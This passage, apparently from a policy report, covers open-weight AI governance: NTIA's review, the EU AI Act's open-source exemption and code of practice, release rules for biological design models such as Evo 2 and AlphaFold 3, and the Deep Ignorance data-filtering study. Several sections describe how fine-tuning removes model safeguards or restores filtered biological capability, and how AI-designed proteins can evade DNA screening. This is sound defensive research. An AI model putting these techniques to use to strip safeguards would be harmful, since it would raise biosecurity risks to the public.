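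Some advice had less effect. Hugging Face wanted NTIA to consider training data and deployment as well as weights, and the working group warned that concentrating on weights could mislead. NTIA kept its focus on weights, as the order required. It described staged release and suggested that the government keep the ability to promote gated access for researchers, but its main recommendations did not include the pilots the working group wanted. Those pilots were the proposal most likely to have produced a release norm, because developers and outside researchers would have had to agree who got access, for how long, and which findings should delay the next stage.

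NTIA's report was addressed to the government. It did not tell developers which tests to run before publishing a model or which results should make them wait. CDT had asked the government to support the people working on norms on these questions, and that support would have had to continue after the report.

It is unclear whether NTIA ever held the meetings on open models that the Action Plan called for, and there is little sign that it did. It scheduled a listening session for March 2026 in connection with the plan, but *Innovation Fund AI RAN Listening Session* concerned AI in wireless networks. In 2024, NTIA had collected 332 responses on what the government should do about open-weight models. Two and a half years later, in September 2026, Hedlin wrote in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that this question had received "surprisingly little attention".

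## The European Union's code of practice and its open-source exemption

The European Union passed its AI Act while American officials were still collecting evidence. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and since August 2025 it has placed duties on developers who offer general-purpose AI models (those that can do many different tasks) in the EU. Developers of open models are exempt from some of these duties unless the model is among the most advanced. The Act leaves out much of the practical detail, so independent experts wrote a code of practice to provide it. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must obey the Act either way.

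### What the exemption covers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. The Commission's *Article 53* page gives the main provision, and its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets the law. A model with "systemic risk" is, roughly, one of the most capable, whose failures or misuse could cause harm across the EU.

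| Duty | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Exempt | Required |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Exempt | Required |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Required | Required |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Required | Required |
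| Assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Does not apply | Required |

The exemption is based on the idea that an open model is already transparent, since anyone can examine its weights and read how it is built. But weights reveal little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright, so developers of open models must still meet the two duties on those subjects.

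The same reasoning explains why the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Publishing a model makes it easier to study but does not make it less capable of helping with a cyberattack. A recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, states that transparency and an open licence are not enough to exempt such a model from the rules.

### Which licences qualify

To count as free and open-source, a licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission lists terms that would disqualify a licence, including limiting use to research, banning redistribution, and requiring companies with many users to get an extra licence. Meta's first LLaMA does not qualify because its licence limited use to research, nor does Llama 2, which requires the extra licence.

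Bans on particular uses are harder to judge. One paragraph of the guidelines allows only those restrictions on use that ensure attribution and sharing on similar terms. A later paragraph accepts "specific, safety-oriented terms" where a use would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory.

BLOOM's ban on helping police predict who will commit fraud would probably pass this test, because it protects fundamental rights. Its rule that users must label all machine-written text is less likely to pass, since it also covers harmless text. Even so, the Commission is more permissive than the Open Source Initiative, which rejects every ban on a field of use. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

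The guidelines also let a developer gate downloads to verify users for security, as long as it doesn't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. But if it collects personal data for any other purpose, the Commission treats this as payment, and the developer loses the exemption. A developer that collects email addresses for marketing through a gate on Hugging Face would therefore lose its exemption, while one that screens applicants for safety might keep it. Developers may still sell optional support or a premium version alongside the free model.

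Llama 4's licence excludes people and companies based in the EU, a restriction that is incompatible with the exemption. The exclusion may also shift the provider's duties to another company. If a developer clearly rules out distribution and use in the EU, and another company builds the model into a product it sells there, the Commission regards that company as the model's provider. A small European business could then have to document a model it did not train.

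A developer that loses the exemption can still publish its model, but it has more paperwork to complete and, if it is based outside the EU, must pay for a representative. This expense is minor for Meta but substantial for a volunteer project like BigScience.

### The computing threshold

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The guidelines add a lower threshold of 10^23 operations, above which a model that generates language, images or video usually counts as general-purpose.

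BLOOM is below the main threshold. Its training took 1,082,990 chip-hours, and each of its Nvidia A100 chips could perform at most 312 trillion operations a second. The total was therefore no more than about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, roughly an eighth of the threshold.

The largest version of Llama 3.1 exceeds the training-compute threshold. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, which gives a total of about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Because Meta released the model before August 2025, the company has until August 2027 to comply.

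A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced models, a standard that rises as models improve. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe, which matters for open-weight models because anyone can remove their safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

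That power may prove important because a model can be much more capable than its computing total suggests. Developers often train a small model to imitate a larger one, a method called distillation, and they need not count the computing that went into the larger model.

### How the experts drafted the code

The AI Office opened the drafting process in July 2024 and held the first meeting online on 30 September. Nearly 1,000 people attended, and a separate consultation drew almost 430 submissions, according to EU Reporter's *Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice takes place*. The AI Office appointed independent experts to chair four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on safety and security.

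The chairs of the three safety groups were the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. One vice-chair, Markus Anderljung, had co-written Seger and colleagues' paper urging caution about opening highly capable models.

The chairs published a first draft of the code on 14 November 2024 and a second five weeks later (European Commission, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024). A third followed in March 2025 and the final text on 10 July, about two months late. Participants could comment in meetings or in writing within two weeks.

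Open-source developers had no group of their own. The European Commission described those attending as model providers, companies building on models, industry, civil society, academics and independent experts, and an open-source developer might belong to several of these. Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs, and the other participants received only high-level minutes. The workshops followed the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they hear but not who said it. Outsiders therefore can't easily trace which requests came from open-source developers or which ones succeeded. Requests made in NTIA's consultation are easier to trace because it published every comment.

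The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reflected the exemption. Its transparency chapter did not apply to open-source models without systemic risk, while its copyright chapter applied to every general-purpose model and its safety chapter only to models with systemic risk. The final code kept this division.

The guidelines, on which the Commission consulted separately in April and May 2025, made a clearer concession to small developers. The Commission had first proposed a lower computing threshold for general-purpose models, based partly on models that universities and non-profits had trained purely for research. It raised the threshold to 10^23 because it decided such models were not typical of those the Act should cover. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide in Hugging Face's community section, accordingly lists research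 models, along with open-source ones, among those fully or partly exempt.

### Before the weights are public

The safety chapter, which appears in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), makes no separate track for open weights. A signatory planning to publish a model above the threshold would go through these steps:

1. **Notify the Commission.** The law requires this within two weeks of the developer knowing that the model will cross the threshold, which may be before training starts.
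2. **Set the limits.** At least two weeks before release, the developer finalises a framework that defines measurable levels of risk and explains which are acceptable. It must cover weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, mass manipulation and loss of human control over the model.
3. **Test the model.** Testers must try as hard as a realistic attacker would, including by fine-tuning, and need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The code considers 20 working days appropriate for most tests.
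4. **Decide.** The developer may proceed only if the risks are acceptable with a margin for error. Otherwise it must add protections and reassess the model, or hold it back.
5. **Report.** The AI Office receives a full report by the day of release, or up to 15 working days later if the developer has sent an interim one and the office believes it is acting in good faith.

The code also requires outside evaluators to test the model, unless the developer cannot find qualified ones or the model is no riskier than one already judged safe. It goes further than the Partnership on AI's guidance for open frontier models and makes developers set thresholds in advance. But each developer chooses its own thresholds, so two companies could test similar models and reach different decisions.

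Samwald and colleagues list staged release as one of eight example safety measures. A developer could limit hosted access to vetted users, widen it as evidence comes in, and keep the weights private at first. These steps are optional, but safeguards must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, and the developer must take its method of release into account. If a model's safety depended on its refusing certain requests, refusals that work on a hosted chatbot would not be enough for a downloadable version.

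The code is less clear about the move from hosted access to public weights. The full assessment must take place before a model first reaches the market, which could be months before anyone can download it. The developer must reassess the model if a later change seriously undermines its earlier reasons for releasing it. Publishing the weights ought to count as such a change, since the code lists the method of release among the sources of risk, but the code doesn't mention it explicitly.

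Until the developer publishes the weights, it must protect them from theft by outsiders and its own staff. This duty does not apply to a model less capable than one people can already download, because an attacker would gain little by stealing it.

### After the weights are public

The duty to secure the weights ends when the developer publishes them. Other duties continue, but some depend on control that the developer no longer has. For example, the code requires signatories to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its risks become unacceptable, but they can't do this for copies that people have already downloaded.

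Monitoring is more practical. Besides collecting complaints and tracking breaches of its licence, a developer can search software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of misuse, much as OpenAI watched forums for discussion of GPT-2. If its model contributes to a serious incident, the developer must report it within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a major cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. These periods begin only when the developer learns that its model was involved, and the developer of a downloaded model may never find out.

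People who alter the weights rarely take on these duties. The Commission generally treats someone as the provider of a modified model only if the modification used more than a third of the computing that trained the original. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, that would be over 10^25 operations. Removing safeguards takes far less, so the person who does it would normally fall outside the rules for providers, though other laws still apply to what they do with the model. The original developer therefore has to foresee such changes before release.

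The code's treatment of similar models could also let risk accumulate. A developer can skip some requirements if its model is about as safe as an earlier one, and it may disregard minor capability gains that do not materially increase the risk. The new model can then become a reference for later ones once it has passed a full assessment and the AI Office has received its report. This creates the same moving-baseline problem as marginal risk. The code requires a developer to find another reference within six months if the first turns out to be unsafe, but that does little to help once the weights are public.

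### Criticism of the code

Randolph Barr, an executive at Cequence Security, complained in AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that only a handful of large companies had provided input and that the wider community had too little chance to respond. The attendance figures contradict the claim that only a handful of companies took part. It is plausible, however, that smaller groups had less chance to respond, because a large company can assign staff to four working groups and a series of workshops, while a volunteer project can hardly keep up with three drafts in about four months.

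The main reply is that most small developers don't need the safety chapter, because training a model past 10^25 operations costs far more than they can afford. Small companies that do cross the threshold may give less detail in their reports and ask the AI Office for help.

The opposite objection is that the duties are too weak for an irreversible release. Developers do not need the AI Office's approval before releasing a model, and the Office may receive the full report the same day the public gets the weights. If its staff disagree with the developer's conclusion, they can demand changes to the next version but cannot retrieve the weights already released.

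Defenders of the code can point out that early notification lets the AI Office ask questions months before release, and that the code encourages informal contact during training. The ban on proceeding with unacceptable risks is also stricter in practice for open weights, since the developer can't rely on monitoring users or closing accounts. These safeguards are reasonable when a developer cooperates, but they work less well when it hasn't signed the code or sets itself lenient risk limits.

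### Signatories and enforcement in late 2026

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026. They include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Mistral and IBM, which publish open weights. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The list does not include Meta or the leading Chinese developers of open-weight models: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. These non-signatories must still comply with the Act if they offer their models in the EU, but they have to show their compliance in other ways and can expect more questions.

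The signatories have formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the code consistently. This lets them keep shaping the norms after the code's publication and gives them more influence than developers that did not sign.

The Commission could not punish anyone in the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to inspect models, restrict their availability and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models have systemic risk. Mätzler reads this as a sign that the office expects companies to have finished preparing (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office has also opened channels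 for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help with open models whose developers can't see how people use them.

The office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has criticised the enforcement as inadequate, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times report that technical expertise is still being built up. A small team can investigate a few hosted models over several months, but it would have to work much faster to influence an open release.

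The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments, left the open-source exemption in Article 53 unchanged. It postponed rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as those built into regulated products, until December 2027 and August 2028. From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, as the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The ban applies to open models too, because the exemption lifts only the duties to document a model and appoint a representative.

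## Biological design models: leaving out data and vetting users

In March 2024, while NTIA was still collecting comments on open weights, a group of protein scientists published release rules for their field. They build AI models that learn from proteins or DNA instead of ordinary text. Some predict the shape a protein will fold into, and others propose new proteins or stretches of DNA. Biologists use the models to develop vaccines, drugs and enzymes, but biosecurity specialists worry that some could also help an expert make a virus or toxin more dangerous.

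Training a model to refuse harmful requests, the usual safeguard for a chatbot, works badly for biological design models because a string of amino acids (the units of a protein) gives no hint of its purpose, as a question in English often does. Curtis, Johnson and colleagues (2024) add in *Response to NIST Request for Information* that a structure-prediction model that withheld some of its predictions would fail at its scientific task. They wrote for Rosetta Commons, a consortium of more than 100 laboratories that develops protein-design software. Developers have mostly tried leaving dangerous data out of training and checking who the users are instead.

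### The 2024 commitments

The rules grew out of an AI safety meeting that the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held in October 2023. According to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*, more than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries initially signed. The number had reached 186 by April 2025. Signatories include the Nobel laureates David Baker and Frances Arnold, employees of Google DeepMind and the American company EvolutionaryScale, and two leaders of the Evo project, which models DNA. They signed as individuals, so the commitments do not bind their employers.

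*Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024) lists ten promises. The signatories treat openness as the starting point for decisions about release. They promise to keep evaluating their software and to reduce any "meaningful" risks, for example by testing a model before release and limiting access if they find a problem they can't fix. They also state that nobody should overstate risks as an excuse to limit open science. But they don't define a meaningful risk, and each signatory may carry out the promises however they think appropriate.

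The promise about buying DNA is much more specific. Signatories agreed to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that meet the industry's screening standards, and to help improve the screening. A protein designed on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it, which usually starts with ordering synthetic DNA from a company. Many of these companies check whether an order resembles a known pathogen or toxin, and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. The promise rewards companies that screen, but it has little effect on a dishonest customer, who can look for a company that doesn't.

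### What the signatories have done since

Rosetta Commons took on some of the work by appointing a biosecurity fellow, Samuel Curtis, in May 2024. He ran workshops and surveys, helped write a teaching unit for protein-design courses at Johns Hopkins University, and co-hosted a workshop in Washington in January 2025 on how to carry out the commitments (see his account in Rosetta Commons, 2025). *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* (Rivera, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) presents the resulting recommendations, which focus on better DNA screening, weighing the risks and benefits of design tools, and regular meetings between scientists and officials.

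There is less evidence that developers test their models. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, cites a 2026 count by the research group Epoch AI, which found safety tests in fewer than 2.5 per cent of releases of biological models. Many developers never promised to run such tests, and many biological models pose very little risk, but a developer usually needs at least a brief assessment to know whether a model is one of them.

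Such an assessment can take little work. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison included one when they described *Protein Set Transformer*, a model trained on viruses. They counted how many of the training viruses infect humans (0.2 per cent) and how many infect mammals (1 per cent), and checked the viruses against official lists of dangerous pathogens. Curtis and colleagues report that independent experts also considered the model's likely effects before the team released the code and weights. Curtis and colleagues knew of no developer that had decided in advance which test result would stop or change a release.

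### ESM3 and Evo 2

ESM3 is EvolutionaryScale's protein model. A user can specify part of a protein's sequence, its shape or its function, and the model fills in the rest. In 2024 the company published the weights of a smaller version, ESM3-open, for academic research. It offers larger versions only as a hosted service.

Before training the open version, ESM3-open, EvolutionaryScale removed sequences found only in viruses, sequences from the US government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and others whose descriptions contained certain keywords. To see what difference this made, the company compared ESM3-open with an unfiltered ESM3 and an older model. It tested how well each model predicted protein structures, protein functions, and the effects of mutations in viral proteins.

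The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, developed the DNA model Evo 2 with Stanford University, the chipmaker Nvidia and others. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* describes how Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained the larger of its two versions, which has 40 billion parameters, on 9.3 trillion units of DNA from across the tree of life. They left out every virus that infects eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, but kept viruses that infect bacteria. This excluded both human viruses and their relatives, as Zimmer (2026) explained in the New York Times.

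Evo 2's developers tested how well the model could predict the genomes of the excluded viruses, and it did badly. They also used it to score mutations in proteins from viruses that infect humans. The scores did not correlate with laboratory measurements of how well the mutated proteins worked. On bacterial and human proteins, Evo 2 was competitive with the best comparable models. The exclusion therefore weakened the model where its developers intended but left it useful for other work.

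The Evo 2 team then published everything else: both sets of weights, the training and inference code, and the training data. Anyone can therefore check whether the viruses are missing from the dataset, whereas most developers who claim to have filtered their data ask outsiders to trust them.

Leaving out viral data hampers public health work, because a model that performs poorly on human viruses is less useful to someone designing a vaccine against one. The signatories who promised to limit dangerous capabilities also promised to help prepare for outbreaks.

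### Whether the exclusion lasts

Leaving data out of training is harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because the model never learned the omitted material. But anyone with the weights can train the model further. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* reports that such training partly restored the abilities that Evo 2's developers had tried to keep out. On one prediction task, the altered model scored only 0.6, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

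Researchers at Princeton University also tested whether they could recover what filtering had removed. Their CITP paper, *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, treats filtering as a useful but incomplete defence.

Righetti and colleagues think that Evo 2 probably poses little danger even if someone alters it, because other public models already do better at the most worrying tasks. They are more concerned about later models. If a developer relies on filtering data to make a much more capable model safe to publish, restoring even part of the lost capability could matter a great deal, and AI systems that write code are reducing the skill needed to attempt it. They recommend that developers of powerful biological models also check who their users are.

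### AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of proteins and how they fit together with other molecules. The company announced it on 8 May 2024 with a paper in Nature and a free website where scientists could submit molecules. It published neither the code nor the weights. Before the announcement, it consulted specialists in DNA synthesis, virology and national security, and it blocked the website from processing a small number of viral proteins.

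Many scientists objected in an open letter to Nature that readers could not reproduce the results without the code. Some accused the journal of relaxing its standards while giving a company publicity. The website was no substitute for the code, because researchers often need to alter a model's internal workings to build on it. Within a week of the announcement, a DeepMind employee promised to release the weights within six months. The company published the code in November 2024 and let academics apply for the weights. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) reports that anyone can use the hosted version, but people who want the weights must show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation.

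This was a staged release, but the first stage seems unlikely to have informed the decision to start the second. DeepMind promised a deadline for the second stage after only a few days of public use, too soon to have learned much about misuse. Curtis and colleagues report that this promise made some scientists question the original reasons for withholding the model. A ban on commercial use also does more to protect a company's business than to prevent someone from making a weapon.

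Competitors soon made the access restrictions less useful, as they had with GPT-2. According to Righetti and colleagues, three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took four months to build Boltz-1, an open-source model that matches AlphaFold 3's accuracy.

The dispute also damaged trust in safety as a reason for holding back models. Curtis and colleagues surveyed protein scientists in late 2024, mostly at a conference in Denmark, and received about 50 answers to most questions. About half had seen a published paper whose safety implications worried them. Respondents were divided on whether safety can ever justify limiting access to a design tool, and most did not believe the justifications developers had given so far. The sample is small and mostly European, but the answers show why the signatories warned one another against exaggerating risks.

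### Managed access

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit that also works on biological threats, wants access rules that depend on how dangerous a tool is. Carter and Butchello wrote its framework after studying six organisations that had set up or considered such rules, and interviewing 15 other people. Their approach, called managed access, combines gating with hosted access, so a developer can require less proof of identity from people who only use a model on the developer's servers than from people who download it.

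| Risk level | Example | Who may download the model | Who may use it on a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will bind to other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of many species, not yet checked in a laboratory | Identifiable users with a relevant affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Redesigns one virus that doctors use in gene therapy | The same users, if they have a reason to need the tool | Identifiable users with a relevant affiliation |
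| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens and checked against new experiments | The same users, if they have a specific project | The same users, if they have a reason to need the tool |

To assign a tool to a level, a developer first considers how someone could misuse it, using a list of scenarios adapted from work by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe. The level rises if the model was trained on new experimental data instead of public data, if it can produce working designs unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many organisms. Carter and Butchello would prefer a full assessment with biosecurity experts, but they recognise that most developers can't get one.

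The identity checks become stricter with each level. At level 2, a developer confirms an email address and looks for a link to a relevant institution or group. At level 3, it might call the applicant or inspect a passport, and look for publications or other signs of scientific work. At level 4, it also checks the project, for example by reading grant documents or contacting a colleague. DNA companies often apply stricter checks than these to their riskiest orders, and can require signed approval from the customer's biosafety officer.

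The examples fit current practice poorly. AlphaFold 3 looks closest to the level 1 example, which anyone could download, yet Google DeepMind restricts its weights. Evo 2 resembles the level 2 example, which would require users to identify themselves, yet anyone can download it anonymously. Carter and Butchello don't classify either model, and an expert might place them differently. But the comparison suggests that business interests and scientific customs have shaped developers' terms at least as much as the danger has.

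At levels 3 and 4, Carter and Butchello would use the licence to forbid approved users from passing on a downloaded model. They suggest developers could instead let users work with the weights inside a protected system that blocks copying.

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, propose a different scheme modelled on the identity checks banks use against money laundering. They think filtering requests can't work in biology, because nobody can reliably predict what a new sequence will do. Instead, research institutions would vouch for their own scientists. A university is more likely than a model developer to know whether an applicant works in its laboratories, so this could make checks faster and more accurate. It would also make belonging to an institution even more important.

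### Who would run the checks and pay for them

Hugging Face's registration forms would cover much of what level 2 requires. The higher levels need staff who can judge applications for as long as the model is in use. Curtis and colleagues warn that a small academic group may be unable to vet users indefinitely, and that if it is required to vet them anyway, it may not release the model at all. They want outside support for any academic laboratory that has to do this.

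Carter and Butchello propose that research funders offer cheap computing to developers who follow the rules and finance shared platforms that host many models. A shared platform could vet each scientist once for several tools. It could also be easier to use than a download, because biologists would not need their own hardware or much programming skill. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines, has committed to such a platform for its own tools. NTI plans to define the risk levels more precisely and build a demonstration platform with partners, according to its vice-president Yassif.

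American national laboratories told Carter and Butchello that they had the computers, lawyers and staff to manage access. But scientists abroad might not trust a platform run by the US government. One interviewee said some researchers might be afraid to identify themselves because their interests could make them targets of funding cuts or intimidation.

OpenAI already runs a commercial version of managed access for a closed model, GPT-Rosalind, which supports biology and drug research. It launched the model in April 2026 and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September (OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026)). OpenAI can afford to vet its customers because it charges them, whereas a university laboratory that gives its model away has no such revenue.

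### Scientists without an institution

Most of the suggested checks favour people at established universities and companies. A biologist at a new institute in a poor country may have no recognised email domain, few publications and no grant, and an independent researcher may lack all three. Carter and Butchello acknowledge this bias and suggest that developers accept a reasonable explanation when the usual evidence is missing. One of their interviewees wanted a person rather than a program to decide. Both changes would be fairer, but they would take more staff time and give a dishonest applicant another chance to lie.

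Hosted access would help any of these scientists who lack the hardware to run a downloaded model. At level 2, anyone could use it, so the gate would affect only downloads. Restricting downloads is a greater loss for people who want to modify a model or verify its results, because they often need the weights.

The burden of gating therefore depends on how many tools end up in the higher levels, and Carter and Butchello expect few to. If they are right, a strict gate on a handful of dangerous models would be worth the inconvenience, provided that rejected applicants can appeal and the service is cheap. A gate on ordinary tools would exclude many legitimate users for little gain, especially when an equivalent such as Boltz-1 is freely available.

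In *The time window before biological AI spreads*, Benjamin Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) want developers to hold back a model with a newly discovered dangerous ability while outsiders strengthen defences. They also want developers to publish in advance what has to happen before the delay ends, such as an update to DNA screening. They warn that developers might give early access only to prestigious partners, although much of the relevant expertise is in hospitals, public-health laboratories and countries likely to suffer an outbreak.

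### What governments have done

Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report any model trained mainly on biological sequences using more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general threshold. The larger Evo 2 model took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations to train, 22 times the biological threshold, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per unit of data. Curtis and colleagues thought the amount of computing used in training was a particularly poor measure of biological risk. They pointed out that one of the most effective models for predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins could be trained on a laptop in minutes. The reporting rule ended when President Trump revoked the order.

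In late 2024, the US AI Safety Institute asked scientists how to assess biological and chemical models. In response, Curtis and colleagues asked the government for standard tests, expert advice for researchers still planning a model, and money for better DNA screening. They also noted that working scientists seldom have the time or incentive to take part in policy, so the non-profits that speak for them may not represent their views.

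Governments also have influence through data, which often costs more to produce than a model costs to train. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, the predecessor of AlphaFold 3, cost about $1 million to train. The archive of protein structures it learned from took decades of research and around $12 billion to build. Righetti and colleagues want policymakers to control access to new datasets that could make models much more dangerous. This would be more durable than asking each developer to filter the same data after publication, but it cannot restrict data that is already public.

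Most government action has concerned DNA orders. The main companies agreed on a screening protocol in 2009, and the US health department issued guidance in 2010 (EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025)). Both were voluntary. The Biden administration later told federally funded scientists to buy only from companies that screen, much as the protein designers had promised to do. Britain published its own guidance in 2024.

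Companies can decline to take part in voluntary screening. *AI and biosecurity* (2024), an article in Science, called the protein designers' voluntary commitments a crucial first step but argued that they were not enough, even though two of its authors had signed them as supporters. By June 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking Congress to make DNA screening and record-keeping compulsory, and a bill before Congress would require DNA suppliers to check both orders and customers (WinBuzzer's *AI Leaders From Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft Back DNA Screening* (2026)).

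Compulsory screening of DNA orders would cover designs from every model, including those whose developers did not filter training data or vet users. It would also suit AI companies, because DNA sellers would do most of the work. The Stanford microbiologist David Relman responded that screening will sometimes fail, so AI companies need their own controls. AI can also make screening harder, because a newly designed protein may work like a known toxin without resembling it closely enough for a standard check to detect.

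Microsoft researchers and partners tested this weakness and used the results to help improve the screening tools. Their data could also have helped someone evade the checks, so Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit, released it in tiers instead of publishing it all. Science published the study on those terms, which suggests that a journal can accept limited access to data when the authors explain the danger and let other researchers apply for access.

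## Publicly funded research on making open weights safer

Leaving viral genomes out of the training data made Evo 2 worse at working with human viruses. In August 2025, EleutherAI, a research group founded by volunteers, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a similar experiment on language models in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). Anyone with a model's weights can usually remove safeguards that a developer added after training. The researchers wanted to know whether a model trained without material on hazardous biology would still lack that knowledge after someone downloaded its weights and trained them further. The paper has ten authors, seven of them at AISI, so the British state paid for a good part of the work. The same month, OpenAI published a different kind of evidence, from trying to make its own open model, gpt-oss, as dangerous as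 it could before release.

### Filtering out hazardous biology

The filter worked in four steps:

1. A language model picked out key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on subjects close to biological weapons.
2. A simple program searched every training document for these terms. More than 90 per cent contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training set.
3. A small language model, which the team had trained on 198,184 labelled examples, read the remaining documents and scored how likely each was to contain hazardous material.
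4. The team discarded the documents that scored above a set threshold and trained new models from scratch on the rest.

Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train a model. But the team used the third step on only a small part of the data. In the main phase of training, it removed every document with two or more of the terms, 8.4 per cent of the total, without further checks. For a short final phase, it tried both methods. The word search alone removed 9.4 per cent of documents, compared with 5 per cent when the small model checked the results, so the filter removed a lot of harmless text about biology.

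The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens of text. The team tested them with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice quiz on knowledge that is related to biological weapons but not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent, against 25 per cent for guessing, so a model could beat chance without knowing the subject. The team removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder version in which the model judged each answer separately. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

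O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability outside biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. This is encouraging, but the models were weak for their size and hadn't been trained as chatbots. Inkling is about 140 times as large, and these tests can't show what a model like that would lose.

### How much further training it withstood

The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. After 10,000 steps (a step is one small adjustment of the weights), the filtered models still knew much less than the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps, so filtering withstood more than ten times as many.

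The team had also tried circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal activity when it processes hazardous material. A little fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models. Most people who adapt an open model mean no harm, so the filtered models' ability to withstand harmless fine-tuning may matter as much in practice as their resistance to deliberate attack.

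10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms. The attacks took about 17 hours on two chips, which would probably cost around $100 to rent. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more. They think the real obstacle is finding suitable text, and point out that the WMDP quizzes and documents cost over $200,000 to make. That may stop a lone amateur, but Tse and colleagues warn that only one group has to succeed, because it can then share the altered model.

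The filter also didn't stop models from using information that a user supplied. The team wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and, with each one, gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer. The filtered models did well on this open-book test, so one connected to a search engine could look up what it had never learned. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can search for the information could read it without a model's help. That is true of a simple fact, but less so if the model explains the paper to someone who couldn't follow it alone.

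Teaching the models false biology, which the team hoped would protect them further, didn't help and often raised their scores on the quiz.

The team published the models and the filtering code but withheld the documents that the filter had removed. The WMDP collection used in the attacks is gated on Hugging Face, so researchers have to apply for access.

Filtering training data seems to be effective at limiting technical knowledge but poor at preventing harmful behaviour. Models trained on text without insults or abuse can still produce them, probably because being rude takes no specialised knowledge. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, say that nobody knows whether filtering can limit hacking ability, since attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. This is a serious gap, because the strongest evidence of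 danger from open weights in 2026 concerns hacking.

### OpenAI's delays and its worst-case test

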